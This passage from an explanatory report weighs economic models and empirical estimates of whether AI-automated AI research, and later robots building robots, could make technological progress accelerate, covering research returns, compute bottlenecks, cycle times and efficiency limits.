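Progress can be fast even below the threshold. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this very roughly matches the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software, chips and spending combined.

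### Jones's equation

The power law follows from an equation for the production of ideas that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. On the right, I is the research input per year and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With research input held constant, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but less than twice as fast if λ is below 1, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

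When λ is 1, the equation rearranges to A^(β−1) dA = θ I dt. Adding up both sides over time gives A^β = βθR, apart from a constant that matters less and less as R grows. A is therefore proportional to R^(1/β), and r equals 1/β. For other values of λ,

r = λ/β

If research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. This is the counterpart of Sahal's identity.

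When AI does the research on fixed chips, I is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ exceeds β, that is, if r exceeds 1. For a given r, more duplicated work (a lower λ) doesn't change whether growth accelerates, but it makes the acceleration weaker. With an r of 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last if λ is 1, and 84 percent as long if λ is 0.5.

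### Why chips did not accelerate

Nicholas Bloom and co-authors applied Jones's equation to several industries and to the whole US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated that one step of Moore's law, which roughly halves the cost of a transistor, takes about 0.2 doublings of research effort, or 15 percent more research. Doubling the whole economy's productivity takes about 3.1 doublings, or nearly nine times as much research. The corresponding values of r are 5 for chips and 0.32 for the economy. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of r for computing hardware, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but suspect both are somewhat too high.

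An r of 5 is far above the threshold, but chip progress did not accelerate, because people, rather than the chips themselves, did the research. With a fixed number of engineers and an r of 5, each halving of cost would take 15 percent longer than the last. To keep halving the cost every two years, the industry would have to increase research effort by about 7 percent a year.

Many technologies fall somewhere between purely human research and full automation. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to A^s, where s is 0 if improvements in the technology add nothing to research and 1 if AI does all the research on fixed chips. Progress then accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

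r × s > 1

For chips with an r of 5, s would have to be above 0.2 for progress to accelerate. Engineers design chips on computers, so s was probably not zero, but the lack of acceleration suggests that it stayed below 0.2 if r was that high.

Bloom's figures are uncertain. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data for the US economy and found an r of about 0.25, but they could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. Research effort and productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Nordhaus had the same difficulty separating the effect of cumulative output from that of the passage of time. Erdil and colleagues also recount earlier criticism that the results depend on how research effort is measured, especially for Moore's law.

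### Estimates of r for software

The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its efficiency, with the number of tests its developers ran each day as the research input. They estimated an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be slightly above 1.

Stockfish had not settled into steady growth, so r cannot be found by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 55 percent a year, by that of testing, 23 percent, which would give 2.4. According to the fitted equation, if testing kept growing by 23 percent a year, efficiency would eventually grow by only about 19 percent a year.

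For four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over a decade or two (four years in one case). They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers on the subject, and combined both figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β. The table shows the central estimates that Eth and Davidson report for these fields. The last column shows what each r would imply if AI did the research on fixed chips, with λ equal to 1.

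| Field | Period | Speed of progress | r | Doubling-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.825 | 1.16 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubles every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubles every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | doubles every 2 years | 3.5 | 0.61 |

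For computer vision, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with anything from each doubling taking 19 percent longer than the last to each taking a third less time. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has a particularly weak basis. Its two-year doubling time comes from the usual pace of Moore's law and a statement in one study that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

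Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these fields and adjust its estimate by judgement. The estimate covers only training efficiency. Gains from other improvements, such as better tools for a trained model or faster ways of running it, multiply with the gains in training efficiency. They think these other improvements could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities could plausibly double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments.

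Each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom of that final range, and 29 percent less time than the last at the top. The adjustments shaped the range at least as much as the data did. Eth and Davidson think acceleration is "at least decently likely" if AI takes over all AI research, but say that nobody can be confident either way.

For language models, they mention only a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI that found an r at least as high as for computer vision. Anson Ho of Epoch AI says the estimates for AI software are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

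In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that AI research effort triples every year, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They also assume that the training efficiency of language models triples every year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives an r of exactly 1. The same method overstated r threefold for Stockfish, but they defend using it here on the grounds that AI software has improved at a fairly steady rate.

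All these estimates depend on what counts as research. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the work that made language models better. But a broader count would include many people whose work contributed nothing. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, narrow measures can grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. If the broad measure grows half as fast, simple division gives an r twice as high.

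Outside progress biases the estimate in the other direction, adding h/g to the apparent r, where g is now the growth rate of research input. If research input in computer vision grew by about 50 percent a year, outside progress of 20 percent a year, from faster computers for example, would make a true r of 1 look like 1.4.

### How fast AI software improves

The output side of the ratio is just as uncertain. The computing needed to train a language model to a given level falls each year, and according to Ho, published estimates of the yearly reduction range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Unlike most estimates, his includes post-training, the later stage in which companies teach a model to reason or follow instructions.

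Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software efficiency doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. They take the midpoint between an estimate of eight months for training and one of roughly four months for running models, even though the estimate for running models also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training time needed to match it on a standard measure of text prediction fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

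These estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely publish how much computing they used, and partly because models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark. The statistical methods also rely on strong assumptions. Ho concedes that one of his papers assumed every company's software was equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has argued that this assumption could have made the estimated growth as much as nine times too fast.

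Ho also doubts that the measured progress comes mainly from new algorithms. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Better training data probably explains part of the gain. Companies now filter their data heavily and generate some of it with other models. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

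Another part may come from growth in computing itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), also by Gundlach and colleagues, compared a modern Transformer with an older design called an LSTM. According to Ho, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extrapolating to a run of 10^23 arithmetic operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two changes in method. That is a huge extrapolation, across five orders of magnitude. If it is roughly right, though, much of what looks like steady discovery was the growing benefit of a few old ideas as companies bought more chips, and that part of the progress would stop on a fixed stock of chips.

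### How much of the research AI now does

For most of the years these estimates cover, AI contributed little to AI research, so s was close to zero. Now s is rising at the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a period from 2023 to 2025 when staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots, followed by one in which AI agents write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that its Claude models write 80 percent of its code, up from less than 5 percent before it first released its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

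OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The cost of the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison 2026). At that rate, the cost would be $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days.

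Code and spending are inputs to research, so they can rise much faster than the research itself. Estimates of the effect on productivity are lower and mostly self-reported. In a survey published alongside Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported a roughly fourfold gain. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that technical workers more generally reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

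Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

An experiment by METR suggests that AI research effort runs into diminishing returns sooner than human effort. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results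 come from a single run on a single problem, so they are weak evidence about AI research as a whole. But they show why spending 100 times as much on agents may produce far less than 100 times as much research.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces to estimate whether AI progress could already accelerate without more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it amounts to r × s > 1. They split s into two steps because better training methods produce more capable models, which then contribute more to research.

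For the first step, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models gain about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect. The second step is the increase in research effort from each additional point. If r is 1, the condition holds when each point increases research effort by at least 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

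Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, they estimate that each point actually raised it by about 9 percent on average. That corresponds to an s of about 0.56, so with an r of 1 the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

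The result depends heavily on r, and therefore on the speed of software progress. The table keeps their other assumptions, including that research effort triples every year, and varies that speed across Ho's 80 percent interval.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Efficiency doubles every | r | r × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.0 | 0.56 |
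| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 3.6 | 2.0 |

At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, a fourfold productivity gain would already make the feedback self-sustaining, but the fourfold figure is probably too high. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, r × s would be 0.59 even at tenfold a year. The effect on research as a whole would be smaller still, since research also needs chips for experiments. The evidence favours the view that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though by an uncertain margin.

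The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If most of the productivity gain came with the newest models, the latest points were worth more than 9 percent each. A fourfold gain over nine points instead of 16 would reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They see reasons why an acceleration might not last but do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming.

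AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Outsiders do not know how the companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, or how much computing power went into most models released since 2024. Without those figures, outsiders cannot measure growth in research effort or efficiency well enough to tell an r of 0.6 from an r of 2.

Experiments could test the causes more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress, which would show how far labour and computing can replace each other. Human teams would be expensive, so they propose using AI agents instead. To measure s, a company could give some of its researchers a more capable model than others and compare the results. Ho would like the comparison of old and new training methods repeated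 at much larger scales, including the effects of better data and post-training, though only a few organisations have enough chips to do that.

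## AI research on a fixed stock of chips: what could stop the acceleration

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that twice as much AI labour does twice as much research with the same stock of chips, and that each improvement immediately starts helping with the next. Neither assumption is quite true. Testing ideas takes chips as well as labour, and a new AI model can take months to design and train. The gains must also run out eventually, because software always needs some computation to do useful work.

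### When experiments need chips

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, it is

I = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where I is research input per year, K is the computing available for experiments, L is human and AI labour, and a is the weight on computing. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). This is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits the total. If σ is zero, research needs them in a fixed proportion, and extra labour alone adds nothing.

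The table shows how many times faster research goes as AI labour grows on a fixed stock of chips. It assumes that a is 0.5 and that K and L both start at 1, so labour and computing initially matter equally.

| AI labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
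| 1 million | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

When ρ is −0.4, for example, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research input approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7 times its starting value. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so once research input has almost stopped growing, progress slows, as it would with a fixed number of human researchers.

Acceleration ends well before research input reaches the ceiling. It lasts only while r × s is above 1, where s is now the percentage rise in research input from 1 percent more AI labour. At the starting point in the table, s is 0.5, so r has to be above 2 for growth to accelerate at all. As AI labour increases, s stays at 0.5 if σ is 1 but falls if σ is below 1.

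The top of Eth and Davidson's range for r was 4 before they lowered it to allow for limited chips. Even with an r of 4, growth would accelerate only until AI labour had grown 16-fold if σ is 0.71, or 243-fold if σ is 0.83. The growth rate of efficiency would peak at only 1.4 times its starting value in the first case and 1.9 times in the second.

### Conflicting estimates of substitutability

Epoch AI has used this kind of calculation to argue that a shortage of chips would soon end the acceleration, citing Oberfield and Raval's estimate that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2025) calculates that a σ of 0.7 would cap AI software progress at about six times its current pace. Other economic estimates he mentions imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times that pace.

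Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each company's ratio of computing to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. If companies bought much more computing per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages, computing and staff are good substitutes.

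Measured this way, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different input, the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and got a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

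The results conflict because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Raw computing became much cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as we would expect if computing can readily replace labor. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one experiment near that scale rose faster than wages. The share of spending on such experiments also rose, which suggests that companies had no good alternative.

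Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. Even the 2024 figure is doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing that year went to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments. Whitfill and Wu also co-authored that later paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

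If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth is the usual one, r > 1. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson accepts that a lack of chips may stop the acceleration but thinks estimates of σ from the wider economy exaggerate the danger. These estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Most cover short periods, and σ tends to be closer to 1 over long periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around the plentiful input. Davidson suggests that AI researchers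 could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

He also argues that research needs experiments rather than chips themselves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the production function, K then grows along with L, research input again rises in proportion to efficiency, and the condition for acceleration is again r above 1.

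The argument for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips fails if only experiments near the scale of the largest models are informative. If a company uses better software to train a more capable model on the same chips, an experiment at, say, 1 percent of that scale still needs as many chips as before. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, but algorithmic progress did not slow. In a later comment, however, he says he is not confident about how the growth rates of the largest training runs and the chip supply compare.

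Small experiments can mislead researchers about how well a method will work at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over an older design was several times larger in bigger training runs. A small test would have shown that the Transformer was better but badly underestimated the gain, and it might miss a method that helps only at large scale.

The long-run record is also evidence against a low σ for raw computing. A commenter on Davidson's post noted that computing for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, compared with perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold for research labour. If the two were strong complements, labour would have become the bottleneck, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Davidson finds this argument persuasive when the input is raw computing. It is much weaker when the input is the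 number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He thinks the exact value matters little until AI labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. However, a 1,000-fold increase in labour speeds up research 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if ρ is 0, and growth may stop accelerating long before labour has increased that much. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 percent, meaning that effective training compute (computing multiplied by software efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

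Much of the disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what will work in large ones. AI companies could study this using their existing records, by checking how often the methods that performed best at small scale also performed best at full scale.

### Tasks that people still have to do

AI labour might also fail to replace inputs other than chips for experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. The research budget is fixed, and a laboratory divides it between machines and people to make progress as fast as possible. The tasks combine through the same kind of production function, so those that remain slow hold back the whole project.

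When ρ is −1, making machines infinitely productive raises the pace of research at most by a factor of

1/[u(1 − x)]²

where x is the share of research spending that initially goes to machines and u is the fraction of people's current tasks that they still have to do. Jones sets x to one third, because labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in official US and international data. If AI takes over no new tasks, infinitely good machines make research only 2.25 times as fast. If it takes over a quarter of people's tasks, the ceiling is 4, at half it is 9, and at 90 percent it is 225. In this model, automating the remaining tasks matters more than doing the automated ones better.

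Jones bases his choice of ρ on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found complementarity in every field, with a median ρ of about −1. But the study looked at differences among the people on research teams, not differences in the abilities of machines. His other evidence is that computers have sped up some research tasks enormously without a comparable effect on whole fields. A computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime to invert by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much.

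He expects the effect to depend on the field. Superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but it would do much less for drug development or particle physics. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but still take time and chips.

Jones's ceilings hold for a given level of automation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lets the human share of tasks shrink as AI improves. Growth can then keep accelerating even though AI never takes over the last task, provided two quantities each exceed 1. One is essentially r, and the other is the number of times the ceiling on research doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the remaining human tasks hold back progress. If only automation does, the fixed chips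 have to cover ever more tasks without doing more work in total.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly the ceiling rises. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model has a 50 percent chance of completing. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. He infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. With a σ of 0.61 between tasks, halving the human share of the work raises the ceiling almost sixfold.

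| Quantity that must exceed 1 | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Doublings of the ceiling per doubling of research | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Both quantities exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of them, so by his figures, a low r is more likely to stop the acceleration than tasks that people still have to do. This relies heavily on the assumption that whether AI can do a task depends only on the task's length. If some short tasks are hard to automate, such as judging which research direction is promising, the human share will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips needed for experiments,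 so his model does not address Epoch's objection.

### The time each cycle takes

Even with unlimited chips for experiments, an improvement has to be finished before it can help produce the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls this delay the generation time. The equations behind the condition on r treat it as zero, because in them the rate of research at each instant depends on efficiency at that same instant. With any fixed delay, efficiency can still grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot become infinite at a finite date, because only a finite number of cycles fit before then and each adds a finite amount.

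Suppose that r is 2, so efficiency is proportional to the square of cumulative research, and that AI researchers initially add half of the existing total per year. If every gain takes effect immediately, efficiency becomes infinite after two years. Now suppose that a new model arrives every six months and gains take effect only then, so the AI researchers work at the current model's efficiency until the next one arrives.

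| Time | Efficiency, immediate feedback | Efficiency, six-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.7 |
| 18 months | 16 | 5.4 |
| 2 years | infinite | 13 |
| 3 years | – | 370 |
| 4 years | – | 10 million |

With the delay, efficiency has risen only 13-fold by the date when the equation without it reaches infinity. But growth still accelerates, from 56 percent in the first cycle to more than 800-fold in the eighth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published before Ord's paper, argues that fixed lags of a few years between research effort and its results would delay much faster technological progress in general, but not cancel it.

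Efficiency can become infinite only if the cycles shorten towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. Ord describes a model published by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which AI takes over making computers faster. Each doubling of speed halves the time the next one takes, because the AI researchers think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the cycles instead lasted six months, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and no singularity would occur however large the gain from each cycle.

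Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. Rewriting the scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, can take seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training, takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains would probably run out unless the slower cycles kept up.

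More efficient software lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips in the same time as before. The company can use the software to shorten its training runs instead, but only by giving up some of that gain in capability. Testing the model and waiting for long experiments to finish add further delays that extra AI labour may not remove.

If cycles shorten and then stop shortening, growth accelerates and then settles at a faster exponential rate. Suppose each cycle improves efficiency by 25 percent, the first takes six months, and each later cycle takes 10 percent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Efficiency initially grows by 56 percent a year. After about four years, cycles reach the one-month minimum, and efficiency grows almost 15-fold a year from then on. Ord considers a path like this quite plausible and suggests that governments could require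 leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### How much room is left

On a fixed stock of chips, the ultimate limit is the best software those chips could run, but Ord lists several other limits that might come sooner. Neural networks may be far from the best possible design, training data may lack information that some skills require, and the AI that starts the process may not be good enough to find the later improvements.

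A limit on efficiency may affect growth only near the end or almost from the beginning. In a simple version of Ord's equation for saturation, the growth rate is multiplied by 1 − A/A*, where A is efficiency and A* is its highest possible value. With an r of 2 and no duplicated research, growth would accelerate until efficiency reached a third of its limit, fewer than two doublings from the end. If r instead fell steadily from 2 to zero over 17 doublings, because each discovery left fewer good ideas to find, growth would stop accelerating halfway through those doublings, after efficiency had risen about 360-fold. If r started at 1.2 and fell to zero over the same 17 doublings, acceleration would end after a sevenfold rise.

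Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI will speed up some parts of model development much more than others, causing temporary "growth spurts". If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only about doubles. Further gains then require progress on the other process. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, if the basic programs that run on the chips use 50 percent of the hardware's capacity, they can improve by at most a factor of two. Other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much more room to improve.

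Davidson names the total number of doublings remaining as one of the two most important unknowns, alongside the shortage of chips. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain. That gain would take about 17 more doublings, so his estimate implies at least the same chance that that many are possible.

### A slower rise, a temporary rise or none

The table shows what each obstacle would do by itself if r is above 1. A shortage of chips for experiments is the most serious, because it is the most likely to prevent acceleration from the start.

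| Obstacle | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Chips for experiments, σ above 1 | Slower acceleration at first, which continues as AI labour replaces computing |
| Chips for experiments, σ equal to 1 | Slower acceleration if r times labour's share exceeds 1, otherwise none |
| Chips for experiments, σ below 1 | Temporary acceleration or none, unless better software also allows more useful experiments |
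| Tasks that people still do, fixed share | Temporary acceleration or none |
| Tasks that people still do, share shrinking fast enough | Continued acceleration, but slower while people hold back research |
| Fixed cycle time | Slower acceleration, with no finite-time singularity |
| Cycle time that shrinks to a minimum, with equal percentage gains per cycle | Temporary acceleration, then faster exponential growth |
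| Limit on software efficiency | Temporary acceleration, then a plateau |

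## Robots that build robots: acceleration below the threshold

The 50 percent threshold applies to a technology that people buy with a constant sum of outside money. Robots that build more robots would pay for their own expansion. Their budget would grow with their number, so growth could accelerate at any learning rate above zero.

Let R now stand for the number of robots. Suppose each one does work of the same value every year and the industry reinvests all of it. The yearly budget is then proportional to R, and the cost of a robot is proportional to R^(−b), so

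dR/dt is proportional to R^(1+b)

(This uses the number of robots in place of cumulative output, which makes little difference while few robots have worn out.)

When robots build robots, the exponent is 1 + b, compared with b on a fixed budget, so any positive b makes each doubling shorter than the last. The growth rate doubles whenever the cost of a robot halves, and each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. At a learning rate of 20 percent, that is 80 percent as long, compared with 160 percent on a fixed budget.

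The doubling times add up to the first one divided by the learning rate. If the first doubling takes a year and the learning rate is 20 percent, the equation reaches infinity after five years. Without learning, growth is exponential.

All this depends on a robot's work keeping its value. If robots sell their work to buy materials and machines, each will probably earn less as their number grows. If every doubling of their number cuts those earnings by 10 percent, each doubling takes less time than the last only if the learning rate is above 10 percent. Robots that also run the mines and build the factories are less affected, because they make what they would otherwise buy.

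### How long the first doubling would take

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) apply this reasoning to a future in which AI can do all human cognitive work. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. In their account, AI first directs human workers, which might produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Automated factories then take over. The robots and machines together can reproduce the whole industry, though no single robot copies itself.

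Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, assuming abundant AI labour but today's physical technology. One starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The paper prints "billion" instead of "trillion", which doesn't change the ratio.) At that rate, capital takes about two years to produce its own value. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of robot labour, and they think better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four, so they settle on a year or less.

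The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because companies now spread that cost over many years. An industry that doubles every year would have to double its factories every year too. Including the cost of those factories lengthens the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human cognitive labour shortens it to about one year.

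The same appendix concludes elsewhere that first doublings would probably take "a few years", which is hard to reconcile with one year. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, every date calculated from it would be three times as far away.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates in more detail how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself using existing production methods. It combines US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others with data on how much equipment each industry holds. By this estimate, the economy doubles in between nine months and 1.2 years if it reinvests everything, with robots, computing, costlier mining and energy, and construction delays included.

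This supports the one-year figure and covers steel mills and power stations as well as the factories that use their products. The two estimates are not fully independent, though. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with pointing them to the capital method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Binder's calculation holds technology constant, so it is not evidence that later doublings would be shorter.

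Both estimates describe an economy already built for growth, but today's economy produces too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for that. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after human-level AI arrives, and another two years to double again. Until robots do most of the work, outside money pays for them, and the ordinary fixed-budget condition is the better approximation.

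### How many doublings halve the cost

To estimate the acceleration, Davidson and Hadshar collect figures on how many times production has to double before cost halves. The table adds the equivalent learning rates.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Equivalent learning rate | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Output |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Output |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Output |
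| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Output |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% | Research |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | Research |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | Output |

They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The next table shows the effect if the first doubling takes a year. It includes the thirtieth doubling because they estimate that the Earth could support about a billion times as many humanoid robots as have been made so far, or roughly thirty doublings.

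| Doublings to halve cost | Doubling-time ratio | Time for ten doublings | Length of the thirtieth | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 years | 0.06 seconds | 2 years |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.4 years | 11 hours | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 6.6 days | 7.7 years |

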